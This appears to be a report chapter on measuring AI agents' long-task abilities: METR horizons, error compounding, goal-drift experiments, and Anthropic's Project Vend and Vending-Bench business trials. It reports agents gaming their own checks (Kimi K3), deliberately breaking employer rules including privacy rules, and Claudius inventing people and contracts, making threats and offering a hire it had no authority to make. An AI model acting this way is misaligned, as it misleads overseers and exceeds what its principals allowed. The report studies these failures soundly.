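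Reports of the first result differ. METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. But the same article reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal's article reports that no model cleared the bar on work that requires judgment. Perhaps a design could be just acceptable without being one that METR would use. By all these accounts, the best models had improved greatly in a year and were near the threshold, while models of the same generation were completing week-long software tasks.

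In METR's earlier evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information during an open-ended research task in June. It also occasionally misread subtle instructions in difficult software tasks. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably carry out frontier research projects lasting several weeks. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used a task called Sunlight, in which an agent conducts open-ended research and writes a report.

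Later models improved most clearly on tasks where a program can check the work. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on such tasks. It relied mainly on a version of a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and on information from Anthropic. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

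The uneven progress fits how developers train agents, since reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a program can score. Any task a program can score can also become training material, so automatic tests tend to cover the kind of work agents are improving at fastest.

Kwa and colleagues had already found signs of this difference in 2025. They rated their longer tasks on 16 factors that make real work "messier" than a typical test, such as limited resources, a changing environment or a problem unlike any solved before. Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones. In transcripts of the runs, agents struggled when they had no clear feedback or had to look for information they hadn't been given.

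But performance on the messier tasks was rising at a similar rate, with no sign of levelling off. If both rates hold, messiness will delay agents instead of stopping them. If an agent's horizon on messy work is a quarter of its horizon on tidy work, and horizons double every 3.6 months, agents would need about seven months to handle messy tasks as long as the tidy ones they can finish now. Their horizon on tidy work would also have grown by then.

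The gap between agents' performance on tidy and messy work had probably not closed by late 2026. In its FAQ, METR still describes its tasks as "much cleaner" than real work and reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it. For example, code can pass every test and still be too confusing for a colleague to maintain. The November results also suggest a gap, but their tasks, such as designing a test or grading an argument, are too different from the 2025 tasks to show whether it has narrowed. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

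### How reliable the numbers are

Two reanalyses of METR's data, published in autumn 2026, largely preserved the finding of rapid growth but raised doubts about what individual horizons mean.

Nguyen and Fithian, who are statisticians at Berkeley, questioned the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They treated METR's 228 tasks like exam questions. A question that only the best candidates answer correctly is hard, however long it takes, so researchers can estimate difficulty from the pattern of successes and then compare it with human time. Their approach replaces METR's curve with a more flexible one:

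log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − b × f(log t)

In this version, a is the AI model's ability and f converts the time a task takes a human into its difficulty. METR's formula is the special case where f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian estimate the shape of f from the data, requiring only that difficulty never falls as tasks get longer.

The line was nearly straight, except between two and 30 minutes, where it was almost flat. Tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI. A model whose horizon goes from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to five hours, though both jumps are tenfold and look the same size on METR's chart. The new curves also predicted results on unseen tasks better, by all 12 measures the statisticians used.

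For a buyer in late 2026, this correction matters little, because it mainly affects models from the time of GPT-4. For the strongest models in the data, the old and new curves almost coincide. It matters more that nobody knows how difficulty changes with task length beyond 30 hours, the length of the longest task in the data. If month-long tasks are about as hard as week-long ones, a small improvement in the model could produce an apparently huge jump in the horizon, but if they are much harder, progress could appear to stall.

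Outside software, the time a task takes a person may also be a poor guide to its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's attempt to measure horizons for understanding videos, in which human time had little relation to whether AI succeeded. Other researchers found a weak relation across a broad range of paid work. In a law office, an agent might write a 40-page brief easily and still fail at a five-minute phone call. A single horizon, however carefully measured, would then be of very little use for predicting which of the office's tasks the agent could finish.

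METR treats each task's length as known exactly, though it may be based on a few people's times or an expert's guess. The second reanalysis, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were less stable. If METR's times were all too short or too long by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a reported 12 hours could be anything from about 5 to 28 hours.

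The trend doesn't change if METR misjudges the length of every task by the same factor. If every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon is also twice as long, and the time between doublings stays the same.

METR also leaves people's failed attempts out of its averages. In the original study, only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. The people who gave up or got it wrong might have needed much longer, so the recorded times probably understate how long a typical professional would take. ErnestScribbler found that taking failures into account raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

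The trend could also be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best engineers. The long tasks would then seem shorter than they are, and horizons would seem to grow more slowly than they do. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

The choice of tasks is another source of error. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 article, pointed out that the best models of that year had horizons between one and four hours, and that METR had only 14 tasks in that range. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could have improved its model's score by training on similar material, perhaps without meaning to. METR's later sets are larger, but the best models can now finish longer tasks, which are always the scarcest.

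METR's results depend less on the harness than the comparisons described earlier might suggest. When METR changed the software it uses to run agents, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon on the original tasks rose from 122 minutes to 164, while Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270. These changes are small compared with the confidence intervals. But both harnesses came from researchers trying to get the best out of each model, and an employer's first attempt may do much worse.

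A difference of 20% or 30% between two models' horizons means very little, but a tenfold difference on the same tasks almost certainly reflects a real difference in ability.

### What a long horizon shows about goal pursuit

Finishing long tasks requires some of the same abilities as pursuing goals. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed runs by GPT-4 and by o1, a later model that reasons before it acts. In 12 of 31 failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. Agents had become much better at noticing a failure and trying another way, as the obstacle test requires. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4. Because o1's failures were on harder tasks, these figures don't show that it gave up more readily on the same work.

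METR's tasks leave out most of what makes a goal different from a task. Each is self-contained and clearly specified, and has a fixed test of success. If METR's results carry over to legal work at all, a horizon of a week is good evidence that an agent could draft the settlement and the court papers, but it is no evidence that the agent would notice the client's doubts or stop drafting when the client decided on a trial. The horizon also doesn't show whether an agent is trying to serve the user's purpose or only to pass the test, unless a reviewer catches it cheating.

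Whether an agent can finish a task can depend more on how clear the instructions are than on how long the task is. In March 2026, Cotra pointed to agents that had built a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into a form the computer can run), each of which would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but Cotra judged that agents already had a horizon of more than 100 hours on software tasks specified this precisely, compared with a measured horizon of about 12 hours. Much of an employee's work is finding out what the specification should be.

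Cotra also questions whether very long tasks are single tasks in the way short ones are. Several people can't usefully divide an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the one before, but a month-long project often goes better if a team breaks it into parts. If all long projects are collections of shorter ones, agents that can reliably do two weeks' work might be able to keep a project of any size going, with some managing and others carrying out the parts.

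Cotra thinks dividing a project into separate assignments probably won't work completely, because people on a project rely on a shared sense of its purpose that no list of assignments captures. Dividing a six-month project so precisely that nobody needs this wider understanding might take two months. The method may still work for a surprising amount of software, since agents cost little to run and can keep documenting long after people would lose patience. A lawsuit would be harder to handle this way, because someone still has to redirect the parts when the client's aims change.

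Results from real workplaces are also a reason for caution. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

An employer can apply METR's method to its own work. It would collect some recent assignments of different lengths, note how long staff took, and have the agent attempt each one several times. Staff would judge the results by the standard they use for colleagues, without knowing which were the agent's. A few dozen assignments would give only a rough horizon, but they would show which kinds of work the agent fails at every time. To test goal pursuit, the employer could give some assignments again to both the agent and staff, changing the client's wishes halfway through. If the change lowered the agent's success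 rate much more than the staff's, the agent's horizon would overstate how much of the job it could take over.

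## Why agents fail at long tasks

An employer can often find out why an agent failed by reading the run's log, which records everything the model received, wrote and did. METR's curve does not show the cause. The agent may have made small mistakes that added up, failed to recover from a mistake it had evidence of, lost information it needed, or drifted from its goal. Each failure needs a different remedy, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

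### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent preparing the accounts for the trust case has to record 500 payments and gets each one right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent and any one of them spoils the accounts, the chance of getting the first n payments all right is 0.99ⁿ. That is 37% for 100 payments and under 1% for all 500.

Repairing errors makes a big difference. If the agent catches and fixes nine in ten, only one payment in 1,000 stays wrong, and it completes all 500 correctly about 61% of the time (0.999⁵⁰⁰). Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the calculation around to find how many steps an agent can complete at a given success rate:

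H = ln s ÷ ln p

Here p is the accuracy per step, s is the success rate required, and H is the length in steps of the longest feasible task. For a 50% success rate, H is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%. Raising the accuracy per step by less than one percentage point makes the feasible task ten times longer, so tests made of short questions can hide a lot of progress.

Real errors vary in how much they matter. A misspelt name may do no harm, but if the agent emails accounts to the wrong side, nobody can take them back. If a tenth of the agent's errors are irreversible, checking its work afterwards cannot raise its success rate above 61% in this example. The agent needs a check or a person's approval before it takes steps that can't be undone.

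### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, applied similar reasoning to METR's data. He proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in the time a human would need:

p = 2^(−t/h)

The agent's 50% horizon then works like a half-life. An agent with a 12-hour horizon would complete a 40-hour task about 10% of the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

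Agents would fail at a constant rate if a task were a long chain of subtasks and failing any of them ended the attempt. The formula for a constant failure rate fitted METR's 2025 data about as well as METR's own curve, with one number to estimate instead of two. People did better than the formula predicts. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, from which the formula predicts about 6% success at 12 hours, but they managed more than 20%.

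Ord abandoned the constant rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a reanalysis of METR's data that added a second number, k, to the formula:

p = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls during the task if k is smaller. The reanalysis put k at about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, the two versions predict:

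| Time the task takes a human | Success at a constant rate (k = 1) | Success at a falling rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% | 86% |
| 3 hours | 84% | 74% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 10% | 24% |

A person with the same 12-hour horizon would complete the 40-hour task 34% of the time. The constant rate therefore underestimates success on long tasks and overestimates it on short ones.

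This doesn't show that an agent becomes more reliable as it works, because a mix of hard and easy tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate during each task, but half of the tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easier, with a half-life of ten. Its horizon across all tasks would be 2.6 hours, so Ord's original formula would predict 7% success at ten hours. The agent would actually succeed 25% of the time, almost entirely on the easier tasks. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves like these cannot rule out even a failure rate that rises during every task.

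METR ran its tasks several times, which helps show whether an agent failed because the task was hard or because it was unlucky. Zhao used these repeated runs and found no evidence that the failure rate falls as a task goes on, and for several of the strongest models in the data it seemed to rise. But this analysis assumes that the first hour of a long task is no harder than the same work in a short one.

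An experiment showed that this assumption can be false. The model Qwen3-8B worked through chains of simple calculations, each of which used the previous result. The chains had either 24 or 48 steps, and the first 24 were identical. The model got those 24 right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 when 24 more followed. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added 144 tokens. The gap was larger for a second model, gpt-oss-20b, tested on chains of 48 and 96 steps.

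When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of a chain of calculations as a separate problem, starting from the correct intermediate result, the model's error rate returned to that of a short task. The experiment didn't test office work, but the result supports dividing a long task wherever somebody can check what the agent has done so far.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues wanted to know whether models fail at long tasks because they plan badly or because they carry out good plans badly, so they designed a task that needed no planning. The model received a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn the researchers named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

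Nearly every model got the first turn right. But when the models didn't reason first, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. The models were almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add them, so the difficulty was keeping track of the total while doing both.

Accuracy on each turn also fell as the run went on, whereas people usually improve with practice. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The largest models were almost perfect after an error-free history, so the length of the text did not cause their decline. But the more errors the researchers inserted, the more new ones the models made. This effect, which the researchers call self-conditioning, did not shrink in larger models.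 A likely cause is that models are trained to continue text, and a text full of mistakes will most likely continue with more of them.

Reasoning before answering removed the effect of earlier errors in the Qwen3 models tested. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, perhaps because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Reasoning also let models do much more in a single reply. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, while large models that answered directly could add no more than about six.

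These models are old, and self-conditioning is probably a smaller problem for agents that reason before each action. But reasoning does not remove every effect of length. Zhao's Qwen3-8B also reasoned, and it still did worse on the longer chains.

Telling models to check their earlier total on every turn helped some at first but filled their context windows sooner, and others made new arithmetic errors while checking. Showing a model only its most recent turns worked better, because the latest total contained all the information it needed. In an office, recent information is rarely enough, because a remark from the first week may determine what to do in the tenth. An agent should use an ordinary program for steps that follow a fixed procedure, such as adding up payments.

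### Failing to recover

An agent fails to recover when it has evidence of a problem but does not respond effectively. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated records of failed runs from three more realistic tests. They judged that the agent had repeated or built on an earlier mistake in about 20% of failures on research questions, 33% in online shopping and 48% in simulated household tasks. In one shopping run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These are rough estimates, because it is often debatable whether a step was wrong.

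The belief-state system described earlier, by Luo and colleagues, distinguishes three ways an agent can get stuck. It may repeat an action that changes nothing, such as resubmitting a form that the court's website keeps rejecting. It may go in circles, such as by switching back and forth between two wrong forms. Or it may make changes unrelated to the problem, such as tidying the case file while the deadline approaches.

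The system chooses restrictions to suit the pattern. For example, an agent that keeps repeating the same steps has to try something different, while one that is making irrelevant changes has to return to the unmet need. If the agent doesn't know why the court rejected a form, it should read the court's rules or call the clerk before it submits anything else.

### Losing information

Compacting an agent's long history into a summary can remove the instructions its employer most wants it to follow. *Governance Decay* (2026) found that compaction silently erases workplace-specific rules but keeps the general norms that standard tests check. An agent might still refuse to forge a signature but forget that it must not contact the client's brother directly. A more capable model helps only if its summaries keep the rule. Someone who can put text into the agent's context, for example by emailing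 it, may also be able to cause this loss deliberately.

A simple remedy is for the harness to store the rules separately from the text it summarises, as the OneDayAgent harness does with the original request. But this protects only rules that the harness can quote. It would preserve "do not contact the brother" but not an understanding, built up over several conversations, that the client feels guilty about the dispute. The remedy can also fail if recent text falsely appears to come from the person in charge.

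### Drifting from the goal

An agent can also stray from a goal that is still in its instructions. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put agents in charge of investments at a fictional firm. The system prompt, which contains an agent's standing instructions, gave them the goal of either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. The available stocks forced them to choose between the two.

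Over 30 simulated quarters, the agents received news of rivals' success, complaints from staff and investors, and unrelated technical questions. None of these messages included an instruction to change their goal. If an agent began to buy the wrong stocks, it received news praising the new strategy. In other runs, the agent first had to pursue a temporary goal for up to 64 quarters and 90,000 tokens, then return to its main goal for the last ten quarters.

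The researchers measured drift by comparing each run with one without such pressures. If an agent normally put 80% of its available money into stocks that suited its goal but only 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.2. A separate score counted unsuitable stocks that the agent failed to sell after the temporary goal ended.

| Model | Drift from the profit goal under pressure, with a plainly worded prompt | Behaviour after a temporary goal |
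|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Over 0.9 | Never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, and kept few |
| GPT-4o | Over 0.9 | Drifted substantially |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.5 to 0.6 | Without added pressure, bought almost no wrong stocks but kept more of them after longer phases |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.5 to 0.6 | Drifted substantially after only 16 quarters |

Agents told to minimise emissions drifted less, with scores between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling agents that the assigned goal was their only one nearly eliminated drift under pressure. This instruction was not enough to prevent drift after a temporary goal, when the agent had to act differently from everything it had done so far.

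Arike and colleagues tested whether agents drifted because their instructions had become too distant. When they replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, agents drifted much less. When they replaced only the agents' own replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that agents drift by continuing patterns in their own record, much as self-conditioned models keep making errors. However, most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

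*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under pressure alone, these models showed almost no drift over 30 quarters. The researchers then had them take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Most models recovered much better in a simulated emergency department, where the agent had to rank patients, so the result depends on the setting. An employer should still be careful about giving a new agent the full history of one that did badly.

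In another of their experiments, the goal changed partway through, as it did when the client changed their mind. The agent pursued profit for 15 quarters, then the researchers edited its original instructions to make lower emissions the goal, without telling it about the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did too when it reasoned first. A law firm that edits an agent's instructions halfway through a case should therefore tell the agent what has changed.

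Some apparent drift comes from unclear instructions. GPT-5 mini scored much better when the prompt explained that the budget included stocks the firm already held. Before blaming the agent, an evaluator should check whether a competent person could have read the instructions as the agent did.

None of these models came out in 2026, so the scores are not a good guide to the strongest current agents. In August, *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reported that evaluators still had no general criterion for testing agents for goal drift, only early proposals. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), from October, explains that drift is hard to catch because it emerges gradually from actions that each look plausible. Making a plan does not prevent it, and a check at the end may find it only after the agent has wasted most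 of its effort. The paper's remedy is a second agent trained to detect and correct drift during the run.

### Goals that are forgotten, outweighed or exploited

Suppose the client says in the first week never to offer the family house, and the agent offers it in the fourth week. If a summary left out the instruction, the agent lost information, and putting the instruction back should prevent the offer.

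Agents may also break an instruction they still have because something else outweighs it. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave programming agents a standing rule and 12 requests to complete. In one set of runs, the rule required a faster but less secure way of checking logins, while comments in the code argued for security. GPT-5 mini followed the rule in all ten runs at first, but by the ninth request it had broken the rule in all ten. A separate AI model that reviewed the runs judged the violations deliberate. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, GPT-5 mini mostly followed the rule.

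Repeating a rule may not help when the agent already remembers it. The employer can instead explain which consideration takes priority, or have the harness block the action. Sometimes the agent's objection is reasonable, like an employee's refusal to put passwords in a program. But a good employee would raise the objection with the employer instead of quietly breaking the rule. Pressure can also make an agent less cautious. Grok Code Fast 1 broke a privacy rule after reading comments about the usefulness of personal data, and told the user that it was exporting records "without anonymization".

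The agent may instead be exploiting a measure of success. If the firm scores it on how quickly it closes cases, it can raise its score by giving away the house to settle sooner. Kimi K3 did something similar on the console chip task described earlier, when it made errors disappear from its own check by comparing the wrong frames. Reminding the agent of the goal may not help much while the score still rewards the wrong result. The firm has to change the measure, for example by having a lawyer review whether each settlement served the client.

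Asking the agent to state its goal helps to separate these cases. A correct answer makes forgetting unlikely, though the agent may still have drifted. In the original investment experiment, the models that drifted most were also the most likely to name the wrong goal. But Menon and colleagues found several models that named the right goal and still failed to pursue it. Some invested new money correctly but did not sell the old stocks.

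### Diagnosing a failed run

The evaluator should look for the first action that a competent worker would not have taken, because the final error may only be a consequence of it. The evaluator should then read exactly what the model received before that action, which may be much less than the full log. Next, the evaluator can restart the run from just before the mistake, change one thing and see whether the agent acts differently. This test must be repeated a few times, because the agent may act differently by chance.

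| Failure | Sign in the record | Change that should help in a rerun | Lasting remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated slips | Scattered errors, although the agent had the right information and goal | Correct the earlier errors | Use programs for fixed procedures and verify intermediate results |
| Failure to recover | An error message or contradiction, followed by more of the same approach | Give a hint about the cause | Block repeated actions and require new evidence |
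| Lost information | A fact in the full log is missing from what the model later received | Put the fact back | Store rules and key facts outside the summarised history |
| Goal drift | A series of plausible actions that increasingly serve another aim | Remove the competing messages or the earlier drift | State priorities explicitly and check actions against the goal during the run |

The remedies can conflict, because cutting the history removes errors and bad examples that the agent might copy but can also remove a fact the agent will need. It is safer to start a new session with the standing instructions, the verified facts and a list of unfinished work, and to keep the full history in a file that the agent can search.

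A single run may also contain several failures. An agent that lost the instruction about the house might offer the house once, then keep offering it because it copies its own earlier letters. Restoring the instruction would fix the original cause, but the evaluator would also need to remove those letters from the agent's context, or mark them as mistakes, before testing the agent again.

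## Letting an agent run a business

Running a business tests whether an agent can pursue an ongoing goal, because no single sale completes the aim of making a profit. The agent has to weigh each request against that aim for as long as the business is open, which METR's self-contained tasks do not require. The outcome is also easy to measure from the bank balance, without judging the quality of the agent's work.

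The people who set up such a trial have to give the agent starting money, suppliers, customers and control over prices. They also decide how long the trial lasts, how much people may help, and whether success means making a profit or only avoiding bankruptcy. The best-documented real trial is Project Vend, which Anthropic ran with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety. Andon Labs also runs simulated businesses, where an agent can trade for a simulated year without anyone having to handle real stock.

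### Project Vend's first month

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, an agent nicknamed Claudius, built on Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payments. Claudius was instructed to generate profits by stocking popular products, and was warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

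Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and used the messaging service Slack to answer customers, who were Anthropic employees. It could search the web and use an email tool to order goods and hire Andon Labs' staff by the hour to restock the fridge. Andon Labs also acted as the wholesaler, without telling Claudius. The shop's full history would not fit in the context window, so Claudius kept notes on things like its balance and expected cash flow.

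It did some parts of the job well. When someone asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products. When an employee suggested taking pre-orders for unusual items, it announced a "Custom Concierge" service. It also refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances.

Its commercial decisions were much worse. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the US, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a fridge where employees could get it free, and carried on after a customer pointed this out. It only once raised a price because of high demand, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a type of citrus fruit. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

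The most expensive mistake began when an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal. Others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without researching their cost. It then bought many cubes for more than it would charge for them, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. Mumford, who uses the case to argue that agents need social understanding, writes that unsold cubes bankrupted the account, but Anthropic reports only a loss.

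Customers also talked Claudius into handing out discount codes, reducing prices it had already quoted, and giving away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

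On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent person at Andon Labs called Sarah. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' home address. The next morning, it told customers that it would deliver their orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees replied that a language model could not do this, Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It returned to normal after recording in its notes an imaginary meeting with security that explained the episode as an April Fool's joke.

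Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode. It cost the shop little, but an agent that invents a colleague can also invent an agreement with that person, which will then stay in its notes as a fact.

### Better tools, procedures and a manager

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes how the shop improved over the following months. Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. It gave Claudius a database of customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and a way to collect payment before ordering. The inventory system now always showed what each item had cost. A person still had to approve purchases, because Claudius had no access to a payment interface.

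The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin became rare. According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to check the price and delivery date of a new product with its research tools before quoting them. Prices rose and waiting times lengthened, but both were more realistic. The requirement addressed the cause of the tungsten losses, since Claudius had quoted prices for tungsten without looking anything up.

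A second agent, Clothius, took over custom clothing and other branded goods and made a decent profit on many of them. It even made money on some tungsten cubes, helped by a laser etching machine that let Andon Labs add logos itself. Anthropic thinks Clothius succeeded partly because its role was clearly separate from Claudius's.

The third agent was a manager called Seymour Cash. It set Claudius targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report back to it. After the manager was introduced, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The manager refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many.

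That was often a bad trade for the shop. Suppose an item costs the shop $6 and sells for $10. A 25% discount reduces the profit from $4 to $1.50, but refunding the full price and letting the customer keep the item loses the shop $6. A manager judged on how many discounts it prevented would look successful even as the shop gave away more money.

The manager kept track of the aim only loosely. In one message, it set a target of $15,000 in revenue for the quarter. A shop can increase revenue by selling more goods at a loss, although the message also forbade margins below 50%. The manager gave the amount still to earn as $12,287.25, but the other figures in the message imply $12,350.80. Until Anthropic wrote firmer instructions, the two agents spent hours on some nights exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

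The Argument credits the manager with eventually helping the shop make a profit, and describes the arrangement as one agent responsible for the goal and another for the tasks. But Anthropic's account suggests that the shop may have become profitable in spite of the manager, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. The changes overlapped, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The employees who shopped there were also getting tired of pressing for discounts.

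Those who kept trying found other weaknesses. An engineer proposed a contract that would fix the price of onions for January, and both agents were ready to agree. The manager's terms covered 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, so the shop would have owed $140 if the price had risen to $1. An employee then told the agents that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When another employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, although it had no authority to do so and the wage was below California's minimum. During a vote on the manager's name, an employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for one suggestion. Claudius then announced that an employee called Mihir was the new chief executive, and the organisers had to intervene.

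Anthropic also lent the system to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where reporters tried to trick it. According to Futurism, the agent started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke. The newspaper reported that the agents also accepted an official-looking document in which the board suspended the manager's authority, and then made everything free.

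### Whether the shopkeeper understood its goal

The Argument concludes that Claudius "didn't understand the central goal: profit". Its refusal of the Irn-Bru offer is good evidence for this. Accepting would have pleased the customer and made up to $85 before delivery costs, so neither generosity nor trickery explains the refusal. Claudius could also have searched the web for the price.

With the discount codes, by contrast, Claudius apparently understood what profit required when someone raised the subject, but did not act on this when the next customer asked for a favour. Its instructions stated the goal, and it accepted the argument against the codes and made a sensible plan to end them. Similarly, the newer models in the investment experiments described earlier sometimes named the right goal but did not pursue it.

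Poor tools account for some of the losses. Claudius sold fewer items at a loss once it could see what they cost. But poor tools do not explain why it kept charging $3 for a drink that was available for free, since a customer had told it what it needed to know.

Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too willing to grant requests, like a friend who wants to be nice. This fits the free items and the return of the discount codes. It would also explain why the manager reduced discounts but approved refunds. The manager had instructions to stop discounts, but it was still inclined to grant requests, and refunds were another way to do so.

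Few shops serve customers who work on AI and enjoy finding its faults, so the losses are a poor forecast of what an agent would lose in an ordinary shop. But a human shopkeeper would soon have learned to distrust these customers, while Claudius did not reliably learn even from customers who were trying to help it.

Claudius could follow the reasoning but gave the goal too little weight against whatever the latest message asked for, so "didn't understand" is too strong. An evaluator could test this by running the same model in two copies of the shop and having the harness in one copy show the expected profit or loss before each reply. If the giveaways stopped in that copy, the agent had mainly lacked a reminder, but if they continued, the evaluator would have to look for the cause in the model's training.

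### A simulated year

Andon Labs' simulation lets many models attempt the same business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year and is scored on its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. This second version added dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds.

*Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* describes a test in which an agent runs a vending machine business. The agent starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, and goes bankrupt if it misses ten days' fees. It looks for suppliers online, negotiates by email and moves stock from storage to the machine. Sales depend on the price, the day, the season and the weather. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or change their offer once the agent is interested, and the agent cannot reverse a payment.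 A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and tens of millions of tokens, but the context holds only about 69,000 tokens. The harness removes old text automatically, so the agent has to rely on its notes and reminders.

Andon Labs' 2025 paper on the first version found that every model failed in some runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged a net worth of about $2,200 at the end of its five runs, but its worst run finished at $476, less than it had started with. Agents misread delivery dates, forgot orders, or became absorbed in irrelevant problems, and they rarely recovered. One Claude model tried to report the daily fee to the FBI. The failures had no clear connection to when the context window filled up, so a shortage of memory probably did not cause them.

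The best average scores have risen quickly since then. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached $8,018 in February, beating Gemini 3's record of $5,478. In July, Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. But newer models do not always score higher. Claude Opus 4.8, released between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, did worse than its predecessors, and Distill Intelligence, which tracks news about companies, reports that Claude Fable 5 also underperformed.

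These averages can hide a failed run. An agent that ends four runs with $10,000 and one with nothing averages $8,000, the same as an agent that ends all five with $8,000. An employer with only one business would much prefer the second agent, so it should ask for the result of each run.

How AI agents compare with people depends heavily on the version of Vending-Bench. In the first version, the human baseline was one person's single attempt, which ended with about $840. Aigazine reports that Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, beat that result when Andon Labs ran it through the model developer's own service instead of another company's. For the second version, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year. Opus 5 earned less than a fifth of that, but the estimate assumes good decisions, and a typical person might also earn much less.

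### Profit through misconduct

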